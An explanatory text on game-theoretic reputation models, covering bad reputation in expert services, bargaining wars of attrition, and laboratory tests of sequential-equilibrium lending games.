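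A customer who sees a high rating cannot tell a committed firm from a normal one in good standing, so customers remain unsure of the firm's type, and a patient firm earns close to the Stackelberg payoff after every history. If customers knew that the firm was normal, the agency could not raise the firm's payoff above the earlier limit of 1.83. Customers would eventually learn the firm's type if the agency published its full records.

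Customers with full records may also fail to learn because they misunderstand the firm. In Jehiel and Samuelson's 2012 model, customers assume that a normal firm mixes high and low effort with the same probabilities in every period. They are right about its average conduct but overlook that it responds to its record. A patient firm exerts high effort until customers are just willing to buy the customised product, then lapses as often as it can without losing them. Its payoff approaches 2.5, even if no commitment type uses a lottery close to the one that would justify this payoff.

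## The honest mechanic: when fear of looking bad destroys trade

A tailor who wants to look careful has to sew carefully, so his customers benefit from his concern for his reputation. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) modelled a mechanic who can sometimes prove his honesty only by doing the wrong repair. His customers foresee this and stay away, so both sides lose all the gains from trade.

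In each period, a new motorist arrives with a car that needs either a tune-up or a new engine. The two are equally likely, and she cannot tell which one her car needs. If she hires the mechanic, he finds out what the car needs and does one of the two repairs. Her payoff is u from the right repair and −w from the wrong one, where w is greater than u. If she doesn't hire him, both get 0.

The normal type of mechanic is honest and has the same payoffs as his customer. With probability μ, the mechanic is instead a commitment type, the bad mechanic, who replaces the engine in every car. Later motorists see which repairs earlier motorists received, but not which repairs the earlier motorists' cars needed. The table shows the payoff to the customer and the honest mechanic when u is 1 and w is 2.

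| | Car needs a tune-up | Car needs an engine |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanic does a tune-up** | 1 | −2 |
| **Mechanic replaces the engine** | −2 | 1 |
| **Customer stays away** | 0 | 0 |

A mechanic who does the same repair on every car, whether an engine replacement or a tune-up, is right half the time. This gives the customer −1/2 on average, so she would rather stay away.

If everyone knows that the mechanic is honest, there is an equilibrium in which every motorist hires him and he earns 1 in every period. Mailath and Samuelson point out that if he is patient, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody hires him. A small doubt about the mechanic's type rules out his best equilibrium, whereas in the product-choice game a similar doubt ruled out a patient firm's worst equilibria.

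### How trust unravels

Suppose μ is 0.01 and the honest mechanic always does the right repair. A customer who thinks he is bad with probability μ_t expects a payoff of (1 − μ_t) − μ_t/2 from hiring him, so she hires him as long as μ_t is at most 2/3.

A single tune-up proves that a mechanic is honest, because the bad mechanic never does one. A new engine doubles the odds that he is bad, because a bad mechanic always replaces the engine and an honest one does so only half the time. Seven new engines in a row raise the probability that he is bad from 0.01 to 0.56, and an eighth raises it to 0.72. After that nobody hires him, so he can no longer prove that he is honest. An honest mechanic has a 1 in 256 chance of replacing eight engines in a row.

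Now consider the eighth customer, who has seen seven new engines in a row. If her car needs an engine and the mechanic replaces it, he earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 today but proves that he is honest. Assume for now that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, so he then earns 1 in every later period. The tune-up is better for him if

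−2(1 − δ) + δ > 1 − δ,

that is, if δ is above 3/4. The general cutoff, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, derives, is (u + w)/(2u + w).

The eighth customer can work this out, so she expects a tune-up from an honest mechanic and a new engine from a bad one, whatever her car needs. Her expected payoff is −1/2 either way, so she stays away no matter how likely she thinks he is to be honest.

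The mechanic therefore loses his customers after seven new engines instead of eight. The seventh customer, who has seen six, is now in the position the eighth was in, so she stays away too. The same reasoning extends back to the first customer, who stays away although she is 99 per cent sure the mechanic is honest. Since he does no repairs, the next motorist learns nothing and stays away too.

Randomising does not save the mechanic. With these payoffs, a customer will hire him only if an honest mechanic would do each repair at least a third of the time when it is needed. A new engine then raises the odds that he is bad by at least a fifth. Suppose there were a highest level of suspicion at which anyone still hired him. If he replaced an engine when suspicion was just below that level, nobody would hire him again. A patient mechanic would therefore never replace an engine at that point, and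 customers who knew this would not hire him.

A more patient mechanic can do much worse than a less patient one. With δ = 0.7, there is an equilibrium in which he always does the right repair and earns more than 0.999 on average. With δ = 0.8, he earns nothing. The result also holds if the bad mechanic is free to choose which repair to do and profits from every engine he replaces.

Ely and Välimäki's main theorem drops the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. He may then get some work in equilibrium, but his best equilibrium payoff still approaches zero as δ approaches 1. If a tune-up brought him much more future work, a patient mechanic would do one whenever he was close to losing his customers, and trust would unravel as before. Customers can therefore hire him only rarely, even after he has proved he is honest.

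This is consistent with the Fudenberg–Levine payoff bound, which guarantees the firm nothing if customers can stay away and so never see how it would have treated them.

### What makes a reputation bad

The collapse depends on customers being able to leave. If they had to use the only garage in town, an honest mechanic would have no reason to do the wrong repair, and customers would average 0.985 each instead of the 0 they get when they can leave.

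The breakdown also depends on motorists no longer seeing the mechanic's work once they leave. If they could see his work on other people's cars, he could win them back the next time one of those cars needed a tune-up. Finally, the repair that looks bad must sometimes be the right one, because an honest mechanic would never look bad if no car ever needed a new engine.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) generalise these conditions in *When is Reputation Bad?*. They study participation games, in which short-run players can decline to take part and so hide what the long-run player would have done. Some of the long-run player's actions are called friendly, and short-run players take part only if they think one of these is likely enough. In the mechanic's game, the friendly action is to do whichever repair the car needs.

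Reputation is bad when every friendly action that the long-run player could be induced to take sometimes produces a signal, such as a new engine, that is more typical of a bad type. The long-run player must also have a "temptation", an action that makes all the bad signals less likely and all the others more likely. The mechanic's temptation is to do a tune-up on every car. Finally, losing the short-run players must be the worst thing that can happen to the long-run player, since a harsher punishment might deter him from giving in to the temptation. Under these conditions, and if types committed to friendly actions are rare enough, a very patient long-run player can earn hardly more than if nobody took part.

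When there are only two signals and the actions lie on a scale, Ely and colleagues find that reputation is bad only if short-run players dislike both ends of the scale. This helps explain why the tailor and the mechanic differ. A tailor's customers want as much care as possible, so he cannot look better by doing something they dislike. A motorist wants neither a new engine every time nor a tune-up every time, so the mechanic can avoid looking like one kind of bad mechanic by acting like the other.

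Letting later customers see whether each repaired car ran does not restore trade if the mechanic is patient enough and his diagnosis is occasionally wrong. Suppose he is right 99 times in 100. If he replaces an engine and the car runs, the odds that he is bad rise by only about 1 per cent, but if the car fails, they rise a hundredfold. An honest mechanic will have a few such failures, and he can still clear his name by doing a tune-up on a car that needs an engine.

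Ely and colleagues also give an example outside expert advice, in which students decide whether to take a class, and the teacher decides whether to teach well and whether to manipulate the course evaluations. If he doesn't manipulate the evaluations, they are good 90 per cent of the time when he teaches well and 10 per cent of the time when he teaches badly. If he does, they are always good. If he taught for only one term, he would teach well and not manipulate the evaluations.

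But suppose students think he might be a type who teaches badly and doesn't manipulate the evaluations. A normal teacher who fears one more unlucky evaluation will manipulate the results, and then he has no reason to teach well. Students foresee this and do not enrol.

The mechanic could escape the trap if he were able to give his first customer money. With the payoffs in the table, a little over half a unit would attract her even if he were going to replace her engine regardless of what it needed. The bad mechanic never gives money away, so the gift would prove that the mechanic is honest, and later motorists would hire him.

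### Do committed honest mechanics help?

The counterpart of the firm committed to high effort is a mechanic committed to doing the right repair. If customers put a probability above 1/3 on this type, they hire the mechanic whatever they expect from the other types. A patient normal mechanic can then prove that he is not bad by doing a tune-up on the first car, and earn 1 in every later period.

A small chance that the mechanic is this type does not restore trade. Each time he replaces an engine, the probability that he is committed to honest work falls relative to the probability that he is bad. After many replacements in a row, the next customer must therefore rely mostly on the normal type to do the right repair, and a normal mechanic still wants to prove that he is not bad.

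Ely and colleagues' condition is met for any fixed ratio of committed honest types to bad types, even a thousand to one, as long as both are rare enough. The conclusion therefore holds for almost any sufficiently small doubt about the mechanic's type. But customers who believed that a large share of mechanics were unconditionally honest could still trade with them, and that belief seems reasonable in some occupations.

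### Returning customers and shorter records

Ely and Välimäki found that the losses are avoidable if customers also have long-run objectives. A motorist who buys only once has no reason to risk a bad repair to find out whether the mechanic is honest, because only later motorists would benefit. A returning customer can use what she learns on later visits.

But long relationships can have a similar problem. Deb, Pai and Mitchell, in *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, study a client who repeatedly decides whether to use an expert. Good and bad experts both want to keep the work as long as possible, but only a good one can produce anything of value. The expert's type determines how often he receives useful private information, and he acts on it with his reputation in mind. Deb and colleagues find that his reputational incentives can be "exceedingly strong" unless both sides coordinate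 on extremely inefficient strategies. They discuss the implications for online content markets and for term limits on politicians and experts.

Another possible remedy is to let customers see fewer of the mechanic's past repairs. In the earlier example, suppose motorists see only the last seven. Even after seven new engines in a row, they would believe the mechanic is bad with probability 0.56, which is low enough for them to hire him. He can therefore replace engines when necessary without losing business.

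Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, shows the limits of this remedy. Short records avoid the collapse only because they never contain enough information to change a customer's decision, so they also fail to protect her from a bad mechanic. With long records, bad signals drive some customers away, and the absence of those customers discourages later ones. This "echo" keeps the market closed even after the original signals have dropped out of the record. Sperisen finds no record length that gives customers useful information without tempting the mechanic to do the wrong repair.

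Records that fade gradually work better. In *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, when records fade fast enough, a long-run player does whatever is best in the current period, which for an honest mechanic means making the right repair.

### Morris's adviser

In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris had already described an honest adviser who withholds true advice for fear of seeming biased. As Wolitzky summarises the model, a decision-maker chooses between two actions, and the adviser knows which is right. A good adviser wants the decision-maker to choose correctly, while a biased one always wants the same action. The adviser and the decision-maker meet twice, and both kinds of adviser care much more about the second decision.

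Suppose a minister asks an official whether to cut a programme, and some officials favour cuts whatever the evidence. If the minister took the first recommendation at face value, recommending a cut would make the official look biased. A good official who knew the programme was wasteful would then recommend keeping it, so that the minister would listen to her on the more important decision later. A biased official would do the same, because she also wants influence later, so the advice would reveal nothing. Morris proves that the first recommendation is uninformative in the only equilibrium.

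The mechanic wants to keep his customers, whereas Morris's adviser wants the decision-maker to believe her. The decision-maker cannot dismiss her, and the result needs only two meetings. She cares about her reputation because she wants to influence the later decision, unlike experts who just want to look competent. A good adviser gives misleading advice because she cares about the quality of future decisions, just as the honest mechanic does the wrong repair so that he can do the right ones later.

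### Evidence from real garages

The theory is hard to test in the field because it predicts that the market will close, and researchers can visit only garages that have stayed open. In a milder form of the effect, mechanics who care more about their reputation would avoid expensive repairs that cars need.

Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, sent undercover researchers to garages with a test car. In matched visits, they posed as either one-time customers or customers who might return. Mechanics often did too little work as well as too much, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the results. The missed repairs fit the theory, but they could also be due to carelessness or incompetence. The study also tested the effect of one customer's possible return, not the effect of a public record of past repairs.

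Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, found in field data that German garages less concerned about their reputation had a stronger incentive to overcharge. This suggests that reputation restrains dishonest mechanics, as in the standard models. It does not show whether the same concern makes honest mechanics avoid expensive repairs, a question researchers can examine more directly in the laboratory.

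## Two patient players and the limits of the bound

Fudenberg and Levine's bound relies on one-time customers, who buy the customised product whenever they expect high effort. A returning customer might be just as confident of high effort and still buy the standard product if she feared how the firm would react in later periods.

Reputation guarantees less when both players care about the future, and Mailath and Samuelson observe that the results weaken as the players become more alike. The two players usually cannot both earn their Stackelberg payoffs, so a theorem can guarantee one of them that payoff only if the players differ in some way. Most of the literature assumes that only one player's type is uncertain and that this player is far more patient than the other.

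### An opponent who is afraid to respond

In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, Row chooses top or bottom while Column chooses left, centre or right. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −6, 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row's Stackelberg action is top. Column's best response to top is left, and both players then earn 10, so a reputation for playing top might seem easy to build and valuable to both.

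Column thinks that Row is normal with probability 0.8, committed to top with probability 0.1, and an enforcer with probability 0.1. The enforcer plays top as long as Column alternates between left and right. If she ever breaks this pattern, he plays bottom for the rest of the game.

If both players are patient, there is an equilibrium in which Row always plays top and Column alternates between left and right, as the enforcer wants. Column averages 9.5 and Row only 2. Since Column knows that Row will play top, she could raise her payoff from 9 to 10 in every second period by playing left instead of right. But this would also reveal whether Row is the enforcer. She would earn 10 from then on if he is not, which has probability 0.9, and at most 1 if he is. Her expected average would be at most 9.1, which is less than 9.5, so she keeps alternating.

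A normal Row cannot reassure her, because all three types play top and she cannot learn from his record how he would react if she broke the pattern. If he played bottom, he would reveal that he was normal, and the two would settle on bottom and centre, which gives him 1. Replacing the −6 with a number closer to −8 brings his equilibrium payoff down towards 1, which he could secure without any reputation.

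A short-run Column would play left because she only needs to know what Row will do today. A long-run Column also needs to know Row's type.

Without the enforcer, a small chance that Row is committed to top would again help him in this game. But the problem does not always require such an odd type. Mailath and Samuelson mention a similar example by Celentani, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer in which the normal player does the punishing.

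### What a more patient player can secure

A threat of punishment has no effect on a player who is already doing as badly as possible. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, used this fact to recover the bound for games with conflicting interests, in which Row's Stackelberg action holds Column down to her minmax payoff, the lowest payoff he can force on her. If Column thinks Row might be committed to this action, a sufficiently patient Row earns at least about his Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types she considers possible.

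The proof considers a case where Row plays his Stackelberg action every period and Column does not best respond. If she expected him to continue indefinitely, her strategy would give her less than her minmax payoff, which cannot happen in equilibrium. She must therefore expect him to switch to another action fairly soon. Each time he does not, his reputation rises, and this can happen only a limited number of times. A more patient Column can wait longer for him to change his behaviour, so Row has to be much more patient than she is.

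The chain-store game has conflicting interests, because an entrant who stays out earns 0 and the store cannot force it any lower. A very patient store can therefore keep out a single long-lived rival almost all the time. The prisoner's dilemma also qualifies, but there the Stackelberg action is to defect, so the guarantee is no better than the payoff from mutual defection. The product-choice game does not qualify, because high effort gives the customer 3 and she could be held to her minmax payoff of 1.

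Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996), in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, found a weaker bound for games without conflicting interests. They assume only that Column will not accept less than her minmax payoff. If Row might be committed to some action, he can count on at least the lowest payoff that action gives him against any response that gives Column her minmax payoff or more.

For example, Row and Column want to meet at one of two places. At Row's favourite, he earns 3 and Column earns 1. The payoffs are reversed at Column's favourite, and both earn 0 if they go to different places. Column's minmax payoff is 3/4. If Row always goes to his favourite, she must go there at least three quarters of the time to earn that much, so he earns at least 9/4. This is less than his Stackelberg payoff of 3 but three times his own minmax payoff.

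In the product-choice game, this bound guarantees the firm only 0. A customer who buys the standard product from a hard-working firm earns 2, more than her minmax payoff, so the bound doesn't rule out her doing this every period, which would give the firm 0. The suspicion that guarantees a patient firm nearly 2 from one-time customers therefore may earn it nothing from a single customer who returns every period. Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas also prove that their bound is tight and that adding commitment types with finitely complicated strategies cannot improve it.

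In the first example, Column never discovers how Row would punish her because she never breaks the pattern. Noise can help. If Row saw only noisy signals of her actions, he would sometimes think she had broken the pattern, and she would learn from his reaction. Mailath and Samuelson describe a 1996 theorem by Celentani, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer that uses this idea. The theorem requires that every signal be possible after every pair of actions, and that enough signals reveal how Row is behaving. If Row is patient enough relative to Column, he then earns nearly as much as he would if she knew his commitment strategy and responded optimally to it.

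That strategy can depend on what she does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each player 1, Column might suspect that Row plays tit-for-tat. If the signals are rarely wrong and she cares enough about the future, her best response is to cooperate in almost every round. A very patient Row can therefore secure nearly 1, compared with 0 from a reputation for always defecting.

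In 1997, Evans and Thomas obtained even higher guarantees for games with visible actions by assuming a commitment type that punishes disobedience for longer each time. In the product-choice game, such a firm could demand that its customer always buy the customised product while it makes high effort only slightly more than a third of the time. The customer would then earn just over 1 and the firm almost 2.67, which is more than the firm could get from one-time customers. Both players must be patient, and the firm must be much more patient than the customer.

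These guarantees depend on which commitment types Column considers possible. Mailath and Samuelson caution that complicated types are harder to regard as natural, and that there are so many of them that an opponent may not consider the right one. For example, a customer may well suspect that a firm always works hard, but she is much less likely to suspect that it responds to her fortieth refusal with forty periods of shoddy work.

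### Equal patience

A very patient player can wait while the opponent rules out one strange type after another, but if the opponent is equally patient, the benefit of a reputation may arrive too late. Wolitzky (2011) notes in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts* that reputation results for equally patient players therefore place strong restrictions on which types the opponent considers possible.

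Chan proved a folk theorem for such games in 2000, so doubt about a player's type may rule out almost no outcomes. He also found special games with a unique outcome, but only when there is a single commitment type. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) studied games with strictly conflicting interests, where the Stackelberg action and the best response to it give one player the highest possible payoff and the other her minmax payoff. They obtained a unique outcome only in the limit, as the probability of all other commitment types approaches zero.

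In 2009, Atakan and Ekmekci found unique outcomes in two broader classes of games. In the first, the players take turns and see every move. In the second, the player building a reputation sees only noisy signals of the opponent's actions. Atakan and Ekmekci also limit the commitment types, for instance by allowing only one, or by requiring any others to distinguish themselves from the Stackelberg type at a steady rate.

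| Result | Who must be more patient | What players observe | What the player with the reputation can secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | That player | Past actions | Stackelberg payoff, if interests conflict |
| Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas | That player | Past actions | A lower bound based on the opponent's minmax payoff |
| Celentani and colleagues | That player | Noisy signals | Payoff from a strategy the opponent knows and responds to |
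| Evans and Thomas | That player, though both must be patient | Past actions | Highest payoff that leaves the opponent her minmax |
| Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer | Neither | Past actions | Stackelberg payoff, if interests strictly conflict and other types are very rare |
| Atakan and Ekmekci | Neither | Every move, or noisy signals of the opponent | A unique payoff, with limits on other types |
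| Chan | Neither | Past actions | Nothing in general |

### Price wars with doubt on both sides

In all these results, only one player has a reputation to protect. In the second model of their 1982 article, Kreps and Wilson made the store unsure about the entrant as well. A single entrant has repeated chances to enter. It is strong with probability ν, meaning that it profits from entering even if the store fights. The store is strong with probability μ. Strong players never give in, so a player who gives in reveals that it is weak.

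Kreps and Wilson let the players act continuously over a fixed period. While they fight, a weak store loses 1 per unit of time and a weak entrant loses 1 − b. If the entrant gives in first, the store earns a per unit of time for the rest of the game and the entrant earns 0. If the store gives in first, the entrant earns b and the store earns 0. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

A weak player cannot plan to give in on a date that its opponent can predict. The opponent would hold out until then, so the player would do better to give in immediately and avoid the losses. In equilibrium, each weak player therefore chooses its date at random. If the entrant gives in with time *t* remaining, the store gains *a* × *t*, so the entrant must give in at the rate 1/(*at*) to offset the store's loss of 1 per unit of time. By the same reasoning, the store gives in at the rate (1 − *b*)/(*bt*).

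The longer the fight lasts, the more likely each player thinks it is that the other is strong. Both reputations must reach 1 at the same moment, since a weak player who was sure of facing a strong opponent would give in at once. This happens only if

μ = ν^(a(1 − b)/b).

If the priors do not satisfy this condition, one of the weak players gives in at the start with some probability. If it fights instead, its reputation jumps to the level the condition requires.

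Take a = 2 and b = 1/2, and let each player be strong with probability 0.1. The condition becomes μ = ν², so the entrant needs a reputation of about 0.32 to match the store's 0.1. The entrant gives in at the start with probability 0.68. If it enters, its reputation rises to 0.32 and a price war begins. Any weak player gives in by the time nine tenths of the game has passed. A weak store expects to earn about 1.37 per unit of time, compared with 2 if it knew that the entrant was weak, and a weak entrant expects to earn nothing.

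A long price war requires both sides to have a stake in the future. Kreps and Wilson also considered a series of entrants who are all of the same type but each play only once. If the entrants are weak, the first one nearly always stays out and so reveals their type, because only later entrants would benefit if it pretended to be strong.

### Bargaining with a stubborn opponent

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applies the same reasoning to two players dividing a surplus of 1. With probability μ_i, player i is a stubborn type who always demands the share α_i and refuses anything less. The demands add up to more than 1, so the players can agree only if one gives way. A normal player i discounts the future at the rate r_i, the continuous-time counterpart of the discount factor.

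A normal player starts by making the stubborn type's demand. Any other offer would show that he was normal, and an opponent who might still be stubborn could then insist on his own demand and expect the normal player to accept it quickly. The negotiation therefore becomes a war of attrition in which each player waits for the other to accept.

By waiting, player j postpones the share 1 − α_i that she could have immediately, at a cost of r_j(1 − α_i) per unit of time. If i gives way, her share rises by α₁ + α₂ − 1. She is willing to wait only if i concedes at the rate

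λ_i = r_j(1 − α_i) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1).

At this rate, a player who did not concede at the start would be known to be stubborn after a time

T_i = −log μ_i / λ_i.

The player with the larger T takes longer to become convincing and is therefore the weaker one. Both reputations must again reach 1 at the same time, so the weaker player makes up the difference by conceding at the start with some probability. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), a set of lecture notes, gives this probability as 1 − μ_i μ_j^(−λ_i/λ_j) when player i is the weaker one.

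Suppose each player demands 60 per cent and is stubborn with probability 0.01, and the discount rates are 5 per cent a month for player 1 and 10 per cent for player 2. Then λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 0.1, so T₁ is 23 months and T₂ is 46. Player 2, who is less patient, gives way immediately with probability 0.9. A normal player 1 has an expected payoff of 0.58, and a normal player 2 has an expected payoff of 0.40.

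Player 1's patience helps him by changing what player 2 infers. Player 2 dislikes waiting, so she holds out only if a normal player 1 is likely to concede soon. When player 1 does not concede, she quickly becomes convinced that he is stubborn.

If both discount rates were 5 per cent, neither player would give way at the start. Each would expect a payoff of 0.40, so delay would waste a fifth of the surplus, even though the chance that both are stubborn and never agree is only one in 10,000. When the players are unequally patient, delay shrinks as stubbornness becomes less likely. If each player is stubborn with probability one in 10,000, player 2 gives way immediately with probability 0.99.

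Abreu and Gul also allow many stubborn types with different demands, so a normal player can choose which one to imitate. As the probability of stubbornness approaches zero, delay disappears and player i's share approaches r_j/(r_i + r_j). In the example, the patient player would receive two thirds.

The result does not depend on when each player makes offers, as long as both can make them often. By contrast, in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, which has no hidden types, the division depends on how quickly each side can respond to the other. Abreu and Gul acknowledge, however, that the order of offers could matter again if some stubborn types demanded one share but were privately willing to accept less.

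### Binding contracts and soft types

Abreu and Gul's model has a unique equilibrium even when the players are equally patient, unlike most repeated games between long-run players. One reason is that agreements are binding, so a player who accepts one need not fear later punishment. In 2007, Abreu and Pearce extended the idea to repeated games in which either player can offer a binding contract for the rest of the game. They found that as commitment types become very rare, all equilibrium payoffs approach those of a single bargaining solution.

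Wolitzky showed that this result depends on players being able to tell commitment types apart from the start. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator loses 1. A stubborn type always defects, demands a contract worth 1 and never accepts less. If this is the only commitment type, each normal player receives exactly 1, because either could get 1 by imitating the stubborn type.

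Now suppose only one in ten of the commitment types is truly stubborn. The rest are soft. They make the same demand but gradually give in to any offer that does not leave them worse off than mutual defection. A player who faces an apparently stubborn opponent demands 2, the whole gain from cooperation, and waits for the opponent to turn out to be soft. By the time she gives up and accepts the demand for 1, discounting has reduced its value to 0.1.

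Imitating the stubborn type is therefore worth very little, and Wolitzky constructs equilibria in which a normal player's payoff can be anything from 0.1 to 1.9. The total probability of commitment types is the same as before. Short-run customers only had to think the Stackelberg type possible. With two patient players, the outcome also depends on how common tough types are relative to soft ones, which an outside observer is unlikely to know.

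### One reputation in two disputes

Most negotiators deal with several opponents, who watch what happens to each other. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) study a central player with two opponents, such as a company negotiating with two unions. The company is either stubborn in both disputes or normal in both. If it gives in to one union, it reveals that it is normal, so it has to give in to the other immediately.

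As a numerical example of their formulas, suppose that everyone demands 60 per cent and has the same discount rate. The dispute with the large union is worth 3 and the one with the small union is worth 1. The large union is stubborn with probability 0.2, the company with probability 0.1 and the small union with probability 0.05. If neither union could see the other's dispute, Abreu and Gul's model would apply to each dispute separately. The company would expect 1.2 from its dispute with the large union and 0.5 from the one with the small union, or 1.7 in total.

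When the unions can see both disputes, the large union waits at first, since it has the strongest reputation, while the company and the small union fight. Every day of delay now postpones both settlements, but a concession by the small union would settle only the minor dispute. The company will therefore hold out only if the small union concedes at four times the usual rate. At that rate, the small union's reputation rises quickly when it does not concede, and the company's reputation can keep up only if the company gives in to both unions at the start with probability 0.29.

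The company's expected payoff falls to 1.6 and the large union also loses, while the small union's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.46. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that the central player never gains from being watched in this way, and that the weaker opponent benefits most when the central player has more at stake in the other dispute.

If the company is at least as likely to be stubborn as either union, everyone expects the same payoff as in two separate disputes. If the company has the weakest reputation of the three, its total payoff is also unchanged, but some of the surplus moves from the stronger union to the weaker one. In the example, the company's loss persists even as stubbornness becomes very rare, provided the three probabilities keep the same ratios.

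Keeping the terms of a settlement secret may not protect the company either. In an extension of the model, a union learns only that the other dispute has ended, not who gave in. The union still concludes that the company is more likely to be normal, and the company may have to give in at once.

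## Laboratory tests of reputation building

An outsider watching a price war or a negotiation cannot measure the probability one side assigns to the other being committed. In a laboratory, experimenters can set this probability, announce it to the players and pay them according to the payoffs in the model. Such experiments can show whether people build reputations, and whether they do so as sequential equilibrium predicts. They can also help show whether learning or a liking for cooperation would explain the same behaviour.

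### A lending game with eight lenders

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game in which one borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender knows what happened to the earlier loans and decides whether to lend. If he lends, the borrower repays or defaults. David Schmidt (not the Schmidt who studied conflicting interests) later reanalysed the data, and his *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994) gives the payoffs for one version of the game in francs, a laboratory currency that the players exchanged for dollars at the end.

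| | Lender's payoff | Ordinary borrower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **No loan** | 10 | 10 |
| **Loan repaid** | 40 | 60 |
| **Loan not repaid** | −100 | 150 |

An ordinary borrower does best in a single period by taking the loan and defaulting. In this version, the experimenters gave about a third of borrowers payoffs that made repaying their best choice, and told the lenders this proportion. These honest borrowers correspond to Kreps and Wilson's strong store.

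A lender gains from lending if he thinks the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 0.79. The last lender therefore needs the borrower's reputation for honesty to be at least 0.79. By the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store game, the lender before him needs a reputation of only (11/14)², or about 0.62, and the threshold is multiplied by 11/14 again for each earlier lender. The next table shows the equilibrium for a prior of one third when the borrower receives and repays every loan.

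| Loan | Borrower's reputation | Chance that the lender lends | Chance that an ordinary borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1 |

After a default, nobody lends again. Lending also stops for good if a lender refuses the fifth loan or any later one, because the borrower then cannot raise her reputation to the level the next lender needs.

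Camerer and Weigelt found that, after many repetitions of the game, play roughly matched the equilibrium. Ordinary borrowers usually repaid early loans and defaulted more often towards the end, but they repaid more often, and for longer, than the theory predicts. Schmidt adds that lending often fitted the predictions too, although lenders occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted. They had no reason to do so if they believed that only an ordinary borrower would ever default.

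Camerer and Weigelt suggested that the extra repayment came from a "homemade prior", a belief lenders brought to the experiment that some borrowers with ordinary payoffs would still behave honestly. Borrowers who realised this had reason to repay more often, because lenders already trusted them more.

If the homemade prior is 17 per cent, the first lender in the example puts the chance that the borrower is honest at about 0.45 instead of 0.33. An ordinary borrower then always repays the first four loans and defaults on the fifth with probability 0.14. From the sixth loan on, the predictions are the same as in the table, because repaying the first loan on which an ordinary borrower might default raises the borrower's reputation to exactly the level the next lender needs, whatever its starting level.

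Camerer and Weigelt estimated the figure of 17 per cent from the data. They found the first period with a substantial number of defaults and calculated the prior that would make borrowers begin to randomise in that period. The result was close to 17 per cent both when one borrower in three was honest and when one in ten was. They then ran sessions in which no borrower had the honest payoffs and lenders did not know that any ever had. Backward induction predicts no lending in these sessions, but a prior of 17 per cent again fitted best.

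Strikingly, the same number fits three experimental designs. Camerer and Weigelt concluded that sequential equilibrium with homemade priors described behaviour well enough to be a plausible tool for theoretical work on product markets, labour markets and bargaining. But each estimate is based on behaviour in a single period of the game, which leaves out most of the data.

### Making default less tempting

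A stronger test is to change the payoffs and see whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, first ran a six-loan version of the game with the payoffs in the table and got results much like Camerer and Weigelt's. They then reduced the ordinary borrower's payoff from default.

When default pays less, lenders should lend less in equilibrium and borrowers should default as often as before, although one might expect more lending and less default. Each player randomises to keep the other indifferent. The borrower's chance of default therefore depends on the lender's payoffs, which have not changed. The lender's chance of lending depends on the borrower's payoffs, and when default is less tempting, a smaller chance of another loan is enough to make repayment as attractive as default. For example, if default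 paid 100 francs instead of 150, the chance of a loan in the later periods would fall from 0.64 to 0.44.

According to Schmidt, both predictions failed. Neral and Ochs found a systematic response to the change, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. A homemade prior could not explain this response, and the priors they estimated from their own data were inconsistent with Camerer and Weigelt's.

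Schmidt points out that the two experiments differed in other ways. Besides making only six loans available, Neral and Ochs matched each borrower with a single lender for the whole game. They also repaid every loan on behalf of the honest borrowers, so a lender could not attribute a default to an honest borrower's mistake. These differences could help explain why the two sets of estimates disagree. They do not explain why the theory's prediction failed, because Neral and Ochs tested it by comparing their own treatments, which shared these features.

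Schmidt re-estimated the homemade prior using every period of the game, but excluded the first third of each session to allow for learning. His model adds a rate of random errors because the pure equilibrium assigns zero probability to some actions that players took.

| Experiment | Sessions | Homemade prior, all sessions together | Range across single sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no honest borrowers | 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 to 0.55 |
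| Camerer and Weigelt, 10% honest | 3 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 33% honest | 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Neral and Ochs, original payoffs | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Neral and Ochs, default less tempting | 4 | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The estimated homemade prior rose from 6 to 30 per cent when default paid less, but a lower payoff from default should not change people's general belief in the honesty of strangers. Schmidt interprets the rise as a sign that the estimate was compensating for some other fault in the model. The homemade prior therefore describes behaviour within a given session fairly well, but nobody could have used one session's estimate to predict behaviour under different payoffs.

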